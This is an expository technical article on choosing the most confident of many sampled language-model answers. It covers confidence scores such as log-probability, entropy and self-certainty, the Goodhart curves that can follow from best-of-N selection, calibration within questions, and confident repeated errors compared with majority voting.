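# How choosing the most confident of many sampled answers goes wrong

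## How a model's own confidence is used to pick an answer

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to get a better answer from a language model. A system gives the model the same prompt N times, scores each answer, and returns the one with the highest score. The score can come from a separate model trained to judge answers, or from the model that wrote them. A language model computes a probability for every piece of text it produces, and a high probability is some evidence that the text is right. A score computed from these probabilities is called a confidence score, and "confidence" here means only that score.

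Confidence scores take almost no extra compute, and choosing by some of them gives better answers than choosing at random. But models also give high probability to some wrong answers, and sometimes to outputs that are barely answers. Drawing more samples turns up more high-confidence answers of both kinds, good and bad, so it isn't obvious whether the most confident one becomes more likely to be right.

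### Sampling an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{\ell_j/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{V}e^{\ell_k/T}}$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the logit of token $j$, $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the person running the model can set. At $T=1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end token or reaches a length limit. Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before each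 draw. For example, top-p sampling with p set to 0.9 keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

Because the draws are random, N runs usually give different answers, and one has to be chosen. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called sample-and-rank, used in Google's chatbot Meena. Meena drew 20 candidate replies independently at temperature 0.88 and sent the most probable one, which is best-of-N selection by confidence.

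### Four ways to compute confidence

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ for an output of $n$ tokens. The most direct score is the summed log-probability:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})=\log p(y\mid x)$$

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it ($y_{<i}$), so the output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Logarithms keep the numbers manageable. If a model gives every token of a 500-token answer a probability of 0.9, the answer's probability is about $10^{-23}$, while its log-probability is about −52.7.

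The average log-probability divides that sum by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

In the same example, the average log-probability is −0.105. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, is $e$ raised to minus this average, so the answer with the lowest perplexity is always the one with the highest average log-probability. Some recent papers call the average log-probability "trajectory-level entropy", which is confusing because it isn't the entropy of any single next-token distribution.

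Dividing by $n$ can change which answer wins, since every extra token can only lower the sum. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, compared choosing by the sum with choosing by the average on 164 hand-written programming problems, using Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python. Choosing by the sum could do slightly worse than choosing at random, while choosing by the average did better. A version of Codex fine-tuned on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample, and 44.5% when the researchers drew 100 samples and kept the one with the highest average log-probability. Keeping a sample that passed the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) would have solved 77.5%. Choosing by average log-probability therefore gained about 7 of a possible 40 percentage points.

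Both log-probability scores look only at the tokens that the sampler happened to draw. The other two scores look at the whole next-token distribution at every step. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability of token $j$ at step $i$. The negative token entropy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so its negative is highest, at zero, when one token has all the probability.

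Self-certainty comes from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It measures how far each next-token distribution lies from the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of quantifying how much one distribution differs from another:

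$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_i)=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,p_{ij}\right)$$

Self-certainty is zero when the model has no preference among tokens at all, and it has no upper limit.

### Where the scores disagree

Negative entropy and self-certainty both tend to go up as a distribution gets more peaked, so it is tempting to treat them as interchangeable. They aren't. Take a vocabulary of only four tokens and two possible next-token distributions, one "peaked" and one "split":

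| | Peaked: (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | Split: (0.70, 0.299, 0.0005, 0.0005) | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the likeliest token | −0.03 | −0.36 | Peaked |
| Entropy, in nats (lower is more confident) | 0.17 | 0.62 | Peaked |
| Self-certainty, in nats | 2.08 | 2.81 | Split |

(A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms.) The split distribution scores much higher on self-certainty than the peaked one, even though the peaked one has lower entropy and most people would call it the confident one.

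This happens because self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, however improbable the token is. In the split distribution, each of the two tokens at 0.0005 adds 1.55 to the score, while the two plausible tokens together subtract only 0.30. In the peaked distribution, each of the three tokens at 0.01 adds just 0.80. Self-certainty therefore depends mostly on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are, and hardly at all on whether one or two plausible candidates remain. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them very improbable at any given step, so the plausible ones affect the score even less than they do here.

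He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) examine these scores as training rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and call minimizing entropy "functionally similar" to maximizing the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. The two are equivalent for one direction of the divergence, since $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)=\log V-H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy. But self-certainty uses the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$, and the four-token case shows that the two directions can rank the same pair of distributions in opposite orders.

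The mathematics doesn't settle which order is better for picking answers, because that depends on what the two leading tokens in the split distribution are. If they are "so" and "thus", the choice between them has no bearing on whether the answer is right, and entropy would lower the output's score for no good reason. If they are the digits 6 and 8 at the end of a calculation, the split is the kind of doubt that a confidence score should reflect, and self-certainty mostly misses it.

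Unlike entropy and self-certainty, log-probability at a given step depends on which token the sampler draws. If the sampler draws the second token instead of the first, the log-probability is −4.61 under the peaked distribution and −1.21 under the split one, so the split distribution now scores higher. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups the scores by whether they depend on the drawn token.

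### What the scores need, and why people want them

The log-probability scores need only one number per token, which the program already has from sampling that token. vLLM, an engine for running language models, returns the cumulative log-probability with the text of each completion. Exact entropy and self-certainty need the full distribution at every step, which is available to anyone running the model on their own hardware but may not be available through a company's interface. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, described an interface that returned log-probabilities for each output token and for up to five of the most likely tokens at that position. Five tokens often hold nearly all the probability, which is enough for a fair estimate of entropy. They are close to useless for self-certainty, which depends on all the tokens the interface left out.

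By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities from before temperature and top-p are applied, so they are not the probabilities the sampler used. At temperature 0.6, for instance, the sampler would draw the leading token of the split distribution about 80% of the time, but the score would still be computed from 70%. Only the unadjusted values work for self-certainty, because top-p sets the probability of excluded tokens to zero, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and every output that lost a token this way would get an infinite score.

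The main appeal of all this is what it replaces. The usual scorer in best-of-N selection is a reward model, a model trained to predict how people (or some other judge) would rate an answer. As Kang and colleagues point out, reward models are expensive to train and often need as many parameters as the model that writes the answers. They also become unreliable on text unlike their training data. A confidence score requires no training, no labels and no second model in memory. Asking the model in a fresh prompt whether its answer is correct does require extra calls for every sample, whereas self-certainty uses distributions that the model produced anyway, with almost no added computation. (The N samples themselves still cost about N times as much as one. It's the scoring that is nearly free.)

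None of the four formulas measures whether an answer is correct, so using them to pick one depends on the assumption that higher confidence goes with being right. This is a reasonable hope, because a model trained to predict text gives high probability to whatever usually comes next, and on familiar topics what usually comes next is correct. Kang and colleagues state the link as a hypothesis and report accuracy gains from self-certainty in support.

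### Voting, and the answers that selection misses

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is the other common way to choose an answer without a judge. It ignores the probabilities, extracts the final answer from each sample, and returns the most common one. If five samples end in 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, majority voting returns 12, even if the sample that ended in 15 had the highest confidence score.

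The two methods can disagree however many samples there are, because voting combines all the derivations that reach an answer, while a confidence score rates each derivation separately. Suppose a model reaches the answer 12 by three hundred different derivations, each with a probability of 0.002, and the answer 15 by a single derivation with a probability of 0.01. The answer 12 has a total probability of 0.6, so with enough samples it easily wins a vote against 15. But the derivation of 15 is five times as probable as any single derivation of 12, so if it is sampled, summed log-probability ranks 15 above 12.

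Voting also needs final answers that software can compare, such as numbers. Two correct programs or two good essays are rarely identical, so each sample usually gets one vote and voting is no better than picking at random. Confidence scores can be computed for any text, which is much of their appeal for open-ended tasks.

Whatever the rule, it can only return a correct answer if one of the samples is correct. Coverage is the share of questions for which that is so. For a question that the model gets right with probability $s$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one correct answer in N tries is

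$$1-(1-s)^N$$

and this climbs quickly. A model that is right one time in fifty has a 99.4% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. Selection is the harder job of finding that one correct answer among the rest.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) measured the gap between coverage and majority voting on samples that other researchers had released. On grade-school mathematics problems, with 10,000 samples per problem from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rounded to 100% while majority voting levelled off at 87%. The gap was much wider for the small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 competition problems with 256 samples each. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, majority voting was right on 45% of the problems, and coverage reached 88%. On more than four in ten problems, the model produced the right answer but majority voting selected a different one.

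A reliable method for identifying correct answers would close this gap, and a few fields have one. Tests can check code, and a proof assistant can check a formal proof. Most questions have no such check, as Bay and Yearick stress, so coverage describes what a system might achieve with a tool it usually lacks. Best-of-N selection by confidence is an attempt to identify some of the correct answers without an external check. A score that ranked a correct answer first whenever one was sampled would raise accuracy to coverage. An uninformative score would leave accuracy at the single-sample level, and a misleading score could push it below that.

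### The Goodhart curve

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and picked the best of $n$ samples with the proxies. As $n$ grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then fell. The gold score followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d=\sqrt{\log n-(n-1)/n}$ measures how strong the selection is and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. They chose this formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, then tested it at up to 60,000. A plot with this rise and fall is called a Goodhart curve.

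Training a reward model on more comparisons can raise the peak. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a larger version of the experiment, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt, in which the highest achievable gold score grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. A confidence score has no separate training set to enlarge. It comes from the same model as the answers, so a mistake in answering can also be a mistake in scoring. The reward-model experiments don't show whether accuracy under confidence scoring also rises and then falls as N grows or only levels off, because they used different models to write and score the answers.

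## What happens to the top score as samples are added

A short calculation shows what properties a score must have for accuracy to rise and then fall as samples are added. In this calculation, the model answers one question $N$ times independently with the same settings, and $g(s)$ is the chance that an answer with score $s$ is correct. For example, if 70% of the answers that score −0.2 are correct, then $g(-0.2)=0.7$.

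Let $M_N$ be the highest of the N scores, the one that wins the selection. Because the samples are independent, the losing scores carry no extra information about whether the winner is correct. The winner's chance of being correct is therefore $g(M_N)$, and expected accuracy is the average of this over all the values the top score might take:

$$A_N=\mathbb{E}\left[g(M_N)\right]$$

Adding one more sample either leaves the top score unchanged or raises it. Accuracy can therefore drop as N increases only if g falls somewhere as the score increases, and it can keep dropping at large N only if g falls among the highest scores. This holds for any score, whether it comes from a reward model or from the model's own probabilities.

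The faulty region can be tiny. Suppose that, ranked by score, the bottom 80% of a model's answers are right 40% of the time, the next 19% are right 80% of the time, and the top 1% are right only 20% of the time. Then

$$A_N=0.2+0.6\times 0.99^N-0.4\times 0.8^N$$

Accuracy is 47% with one sample, peaks at 70% with 13, falls to 42% with 100, and approaches 20% as more are added. The unreliable top 1% of answers by confidence barely affects single-sample accuracy, which would rise only from 47% to 48% if those answers were right 80% of the time. But with 100 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one is in that 1%, and the chosen answer then comes from there.

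Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into an exact statement about each extra sample. Let $Q(u)$ be the chance that an answer is correct when a share $u$ of the model's answers score below it. The gain from going from N samples to N + 1 is

$$A_{N+1}-A_N=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the first N samples all fall below level $u$ and the new one lands above it. It is largest at $u=N/(N+1)$. So the hundredth sample helps if answers get better as the score rises around its 99th percentile, and hurts if they get worse. Changes in answer quality around the middle of the score distribution have almost no effect by then.

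Gui and colleagues also prove that the accuracy curve can't have more turns than g has. If g rises to a single peak and then falls, accuracy has at most one peak, and once an extra sample stops helping, no later sample helps. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) had made a stronger claim in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, that under best-of-N selection any bounded measure of true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This is false in general, because g can turn several times. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of answers are right 50% of the time, the next 40% are right 20% of the time, the next 9.9% are right 70% of the time, and the top 0.1% are right 20% of the time. Accuracy then falls from 40% with one sample to 37% with two, rises to 67% with 45, and eventually falls towards 20%.

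### Calibration has to hold within each question

Suppose a score can be read as a probability and is calibrated within the question, so that 70% of the answers to that question with a score of 0.7 are correct, and likewise at every other level. Then $g(s)=s$, which rises everywhere, so there is no Goodhart curve. An uncalibrated score, even a wildly overconfident one, also avoids the curve as long as a higher score always means a better chance of being right.

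The words "within the question" matter a lot here. People usually measure calibration over many questions at once, and a score can pass that test perfectly while being backwards on every single question:

| | Answers scoring 0.7 | Answers scoring 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 25% of samples, 100% correct | 75% of samples, 90% correct |
| Question B | 75% of samples, 60% correct | 25% of samples, 50% correct |
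| Both together | 70% correct | 80% correct |

In the bottom row, the score is perfectly calibrated overall, but on each question the higher-scoring answers are less often correct. Choosing the top score therefore lowers average accuracy from 75% with one sample towards 70% with many. The score looks good overall only because it is higher on the easier question. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found a mild version of this in verifier scores for AI-written software fixes. A correct fix outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the comparison mixed tasks, and 75% of the time within a task.

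Khalaf and colleagues attribute falling accuracy to the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bid in an auction to overestimate what the item is worth. The top score among many samples does tend to overestimate quality, but that alone doesn't make accuracy fall. Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, plus noise drawn from the same normal distribution. As N increases, the top score grows without limit and becomes more inflated, but g still rises everywhere and accuracy approaches 100%.

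### Correct and wrong answers compete at the top

Whether g turns down depends on how the scores of correct and wrong answers are distributed. Let $p$ be the share of samples that are correct, and let $f_c$ and $f_w$ be the probability densities of the scores of correct and wrong answers. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with score $s$ is correct:

$$\frac{g(s)}{1-g(s)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{f_c(s)}{f_w(s)}$$

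So g falls wherever wrong answers become more common relative to correct ones as the score rises. At the highest scores, accuracy tends to 100% if the ratio $f_c/f_w$ grows without limit, to zero if the ratio shrinks to zero, and to $p$, the accuracy without selection, if the ratio approaches 1.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe this as a competition between correct and wrong answers. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, then $n$ samples contain about $np$ correct answers and $n(1-p)$ wrong ones. Selection succeeds if the best correct answer scores higher than the best wrong one. As $n$ grows, both top scores move into the upper tails of their distributions, so the result depends on those tails.

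The start of the curve depends on something else. With two samples, the score matters only when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. If the correct one scores higher with probability $q$, then

$$A_2-A_1=p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

so a second sample helps exactly when $q$ is above one half. Combining the two possible starts with the two possible endings gives four phases:

| Is a correct answer more likely to outscore a wrong one? | Which answers dominate the upper tail? | Accuracy as samples are added |
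|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Keeps improving |
| No | Correct | Falls at first, then recovers |
| Yes | Wrong | Rises, then falls (a Goodhart curve) |
| No | Wrong | Keeps getting worse |

The table gives the typical shapes. There is also a borderline case, in which neither side dominates and accuracy settles somewhere in between.

Accuracy can improve slowly even in the first phase. With a perfect judge, accuracy equals coverage, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, $n$. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect score the error can shrink much more slowly, roughly as a power of $n$ when scores are normally distributed and vary more among correct answers than among incorrect ones.

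### The normal case, worked through

Suppose both kinds of score are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The Goodhart phase then occurs when

$$\mu_c>\mu_w\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma_w>\sigma_c$$

In words, correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers are more spread out. To see why this produces a fall, note that the largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. The gap between the means stays fixed while the second term keeps growing, and it grows faster for the wrong answers. Setting the two maxima equal gives the point at which the wrong answers catch up:

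$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose the gap between the means is 0.5 and the standard deviation for correct answers is 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2, g peaks about 1.1 above the correct mean and $n^*$ is about 23. If it is 1.1, g peaks about 2.4 above the correct mean and $n^*$ is about 270,000, so a difference of 0.1 in the spread of wrong answers moves the turning point by a factor of more than ten thousand.

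It is tempting to read $n^*$ as the best number of samples. Yano and colleagues say that it isn't the exact optimum, only the approximate scale at which the wrong answers catch up, though they report good agreement with the optimum in their simulations. In these two examples the agreement is poor. Working out $A_N$ numerically, with half of all samples correct, gives:

| Number of samples | Accuracy if wrong answers have SD 1.2 | Accuracy if wrong answers have SD 1.1 |
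|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% |
| 100 | 54% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 62% |

Accuracy peaks at about 7 samples in the first case and about 110 in the second, far fewer than $n^*$ in both, because $g$ starts to fall well before the wrong answers have fully caught up. At $n^*$, accuracy is still 58% in the first case and 57% in the second, so selection still does better than a single sample.

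The formula also leaves out $p$, the share of samples that are correct. If correct answers are rare, many more wrong answers could get the top score. With a standard deviation of 1.2 for wrong answers and 5% of samples correct, the best wrong answer typically beats the best correct one at every $n$, so there is no catching-up point. Accuracy still rises at first, but never exceeds 8%.

A Goodhart curve can also arise when the scores of wrong answers are no more spread out than those of correct ones. Gui and colleagues consider scores equal to true quality plus noise, with the same noise distribution for correct and wrong answers. With normal noise, accuracy never falls as samples are added. But if the noise occasionally takes extreme values, as it does under Student's t-distribution, a very high score mostly reflects extreme noise, and accuracy eventually falls back to the single-sample level.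 In their example with half of the samples correct and three degrees of freedom (a fairly heavy tail), accuracy peaks at 11 samples.

### A fall can exist and never be seen

In the second column of results above, accuracy tends to zero as samples are added, but nobody would notice this in an ordinary experiment. Accuracy falls by only about one percentage point from its peak at 110 samples to 1,000 samples, which is less than the standard error of about two points on a benchmark of 500 such questions. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 samples would probably report a plateau.

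Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two scores behave identically except in the top fraction $\delta$ of answers, their accuracies with N samples differ by at most $N\delta$. A flaw that affects one answer in a million can change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points at 1,000 samples, however bad those answers are. So measuring accuracy up to any finite N cannot rule out a fall at larger N.

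A fall that begins only after a million samples doesn't matter in practice to someone who draws 64. It is more useful to know whether g turns down within roughly the top 1/N of scores, for the values of N that people use.

### How often reward models meet the condition

Yano and colleagues studied how real scores behave using a public collection of 10,000 samples per problem, covering 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model that answered it. The problems came from mathematics, formal proof and programming. Six reward models scored the samples, and the researchers simulated best-of-N selection by drawing subsets.

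Across three sets of samples, each scored by the six reward models, correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. On individual problems, about 71% of cases met both parts of the condition for a Goodhart curve.

For four of the reward models, the researchers list overall accuracy at budgets from 32 to 8,192 samples, and it rose throughout. Under one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it went from 33% to 39%, even though accuracy on the problems the researchers class as reward hacking fell from 16% to 5%. Gains on the other problems outweighed that fall.

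Part of the explanation must be that $n^*$ is often enormous. Another part is probably that variance is a crude guide to the upper tail, since it depends on unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, and only the high ones can be the top score. In 12 of the 18 combinations, wrong answers' scores had a longer tail downwards than upwards. The fit of the normal distribution also varied. On competition problems answered by the model Pythia-12B, wrong answers' scores passed a standard test of normality for about 5% of them under one reward model and 45% under another.

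*UniScale* (2026) contains a case where the normal condition would mislead badly. Over 105,840 samples, a verifier gave correct answers a mean score of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and wrong answers a mean of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an $n^*$ of about 28. But the correct answers were bunched up close to 1.0, while the wrong ones were widely scattered at lower scores. The larger spread of the wrong answers came mostly from low scores, which are harmless. (These figures pool many questions, so they don't settle what happens within any one of them.)

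Two other experiments with reward models show how much the outcome depends on the scorer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them with an openly available reward model. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at 79% and fell to 72% at 512 samples. On a set of hard and varied reasoning tasks, for which the reward model was much less suited, accuracy peaked at 17% and ended below 2%. A Goodhart curve can therefore appear at sample budgets that people use.

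Gui and colleagues found few such falls. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, and only one of the 65 combinations showed a statistically clear rise and fall. In that combination, accuracy on a programming task peaked at two samples and was 6 points lower at 32. Three other reward models lowered programming accuracy from the start. Their simulations also show that accuracy can fall even when the score ranks answers well. In one simulated case where accuracy fell, the score put pairs of answers in the right order 83% of the time.

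### What carries over to confidence scores

All of these measurements come from separate reward models and verifiers. The argument about g also applies to confidence scores, because it doesn't depend on where a score comes from. But it would be a guess to infer from these measurements that wrong answers also have the heavier upper tail under confidence scoring.

The normal formula may not fit these scores. A normal distribution has no maximum, but log-probability scores and negative entropy can't exceed zero. Near that limit, whether the top-scoring answer is correct depends on whether correct or wrong answers get closer to zero, which can't be determined from a mean and a standard deviation. A wrong answer that the model writes with near certainty at every token will score close to zero, however narrow the spread of the other wrong answers' scores. Self-certainty has no upper limit, so comparing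 it with an unbounded distribution is at least possible.

Real outputs are also discrete. A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many outputs, so there is a highest score that sampling can reach. Iyengar gives the exact accuracy for scores that take separate values and may tie. Let $R_b$ be the probability that a sample's score is at most the value $b$, let $R_{b-1}$ be the same for the next value down, and let $g_b$ be the share of answers with score $b$ that are correct. Then

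$$A_N=\sum_b\left(R_b^N-R_{b-1}^N\right)g_b$$

The bracket is the probability that $b$ is the top score among N samples. As N grows, this probability approaches 1 for the highest reachable score, and accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among samples with that score. If only one output has that score, the limit for the question is 100% or 0%, depending on whether that output is correct. When the score is summed log-probability, that output is the most probable one, unless the sampler's settings exclude it.

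Reaching this limit can take an impractical number of samples. An output with a probability of $10^{-23}$, like the 500-token answer considered earlier, would take about $10^{23}$ samples to appear. For short answers, a few dozen samples may be enough. With unlimited samples, accuracy on a benchmark would equal the share of questions whose highest-scoring reachable output is correct. This can be higher or lower than the accuracy of a single sample, so choosing the most confident answer from more samples would help some models and hurt others.

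## Confident errors that the model repeats

Some of a model's wrong answers are slips that vary from sample to sample. Others are shared misconceptions, which recur across samples, often through different reasoning. These cause trouble for any method that picks an answer without an external check. Voting selects them because they are common, and confidence scoring may select them too, because the model often writes them as fluently as its correct answers.

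### How a model comes to repeat a mistake

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, including their mistakes. If most of the sentences about a topic repeat a myth, a model that has learned its training text well gives the myth a high probability. These errors are called imitative falsehoods.

A model can also repeat a wrong answer because a faulty method is tempting. Suppose a car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 40 km/h, because the slow leg takes twice as long, but averaging the two speeds gives 45. One sample might add the speeds and halve the sum, another might take the midpoint, and both would get 45. Misreading the question can also produce repeated errors. If a boy shares 24 apples equally among himself and three friends, a model that overlooks "himself" divides by three and gets 8 instead of 6, even though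 its arithmetic is correct.

On multiple-choice questions, a model can also repeat an error because it prefers options in certain positions in the list. Ding (2026) shuffled the options in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* and found that part of the agreement among a model's samples came from position. Nobody seems to know how much each cause contributes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suggest that misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training are causes, but leave the question to future experiments.

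These errors can be both frequent and confident because the same probabilities determine how often the model samples an answer and how high that answer scores. If a model answers directly and gives "45" a probability of 0.45, about 45% of its samples are "45", and each has a summed log-probability of log 0.45.

The link is weaker when the model writes out its reasoning. The mistake may happen at a single step, where the model writes "take the average" with a probability of 0.6. The wrong answer then follows from that step, so the model may be nearly certain of every remaining token. In a 500-token answer, that step lowers the average log-probability by only about 0.001.

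Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this kind of dilution on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo wrote about 602 tokens per answer. The average entropy was 0.0536 nats for the answer token and 0.2232 nats per token for the whole output. Excluding the answer token changed the whole-output average only slightly, to 0.2237, so that average almost entirely measures the prose.

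### Wrong with certainty, on questions the model can answer

A model can also make a confident error on a question it normally gets right. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) gave short factual questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right in all six attempts. They then placed harmless text before the question. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

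Under realistic prompts, the models wrongly answered 4% to 11% of the questions they knew, and 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty. To check that the models still had the knowledge, the researchers shifted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On one of the two question sets, this corrected 16% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 6% of the errors on questions the models had never answered correctly.

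In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the first answer token. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on questions the model knew the answer to were above the certainty threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. Correct answers were still more certain overall, but the confident errors weren't random. Of all the confident errors that Llama made under two differently worded prompts, 27% appeared under both, compared with about 4% expected for random sets of errors of the same size.

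Best-of-N selection draws all its samples from one prompt. If the wording of that prompt causes an error, each new sample comes from the same wording.

### Why semantic entropy misses consistent errors

Semantic entropy is a popular way to detect errors from disagreement among sampled answers. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) aims the method at arbitrary errors, meaning those where the answer changes with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might correctly say KRAS G12C on one run and say KRAS G12D on the next. The paper sets aside errors that a model makes consistently, whether from common misconceptions in its training data or from systematic failures of reasoning. If every sample gives the same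 wrong answer, semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when every sample is right.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, is a hard test for this reason. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones. Wrong answers therefore look less certain on average, but the difference is small compared with the spread of the scores. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen correct one.

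Tan and colleagues isolated the consistent errors. They generated one answer by always taking the likeliest token, then drew 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested detectors on four models and two sets of factual questions:

| Detector | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
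| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |

Semantic entropy is almost bound to fail here, since these errors are defined as ones where the samples don't disagree. The second row is more informative because the definition doesn't force token probability to fail, yet it did little better than guessing on these errors, and sometimes worse.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but they made self-consistent errors about as often as the smaller models or slightly more often.

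When errors are this consistent, though, a selection rule can't help much. If all 16 sampled answers are the same wrong one, the correct answer is probably rare or absent in the model's output. The selection rule matters most on questions where the samples disagree.

### What voting does with a common error

Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of samples on a divided question grows, the winner of the vote becomes the mode, the model's single most probable final answer. This happens because the share of samples ending in each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. Voting accuracy therefore tends to 100% if the mode is correct and to zero if it is wrong. Even when the mode is wrong, coverage tends to 100% as long as the model has any chance of producing the correct answer. Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy levels off at the share of questions whose mode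 is correct.

Repeated errors account for the gaps that Bay and Yearick measured between coverage and voting. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting levelled off at 97% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 87% for the 8B model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, voting by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had nearly levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, while coverage reached 88% with all 256.

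The MATH-500 data also show how much voting depends on errors being scattered. More than half of the samples were correct on only 20% of the problems, yet voting got 45% of the problems right. So in more than half of the problems that voting got right, at most half of the samples were correct, and the correct answer won because the wrong samples were split among different answers. A misconception shared across samples removes that advantage.

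Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and compared the vote with a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because many questions lost a little while a few gained a lot. The largest loss on a question was 47 percentage points, and the largest gain was 70. The Qwen result is more informative because Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely better than guessing among four options.

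Stronger models can be more consistent without being more accurate. Ding analysed runs of 50 samples per question submitted by 53 graduate students. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of the cases, and its agreed answer was wrong in 36% of those. The students hadn't recorded which versions of the models they used, but a smaller rerun with fixed versions also showed higher agreement at equal accuracy.

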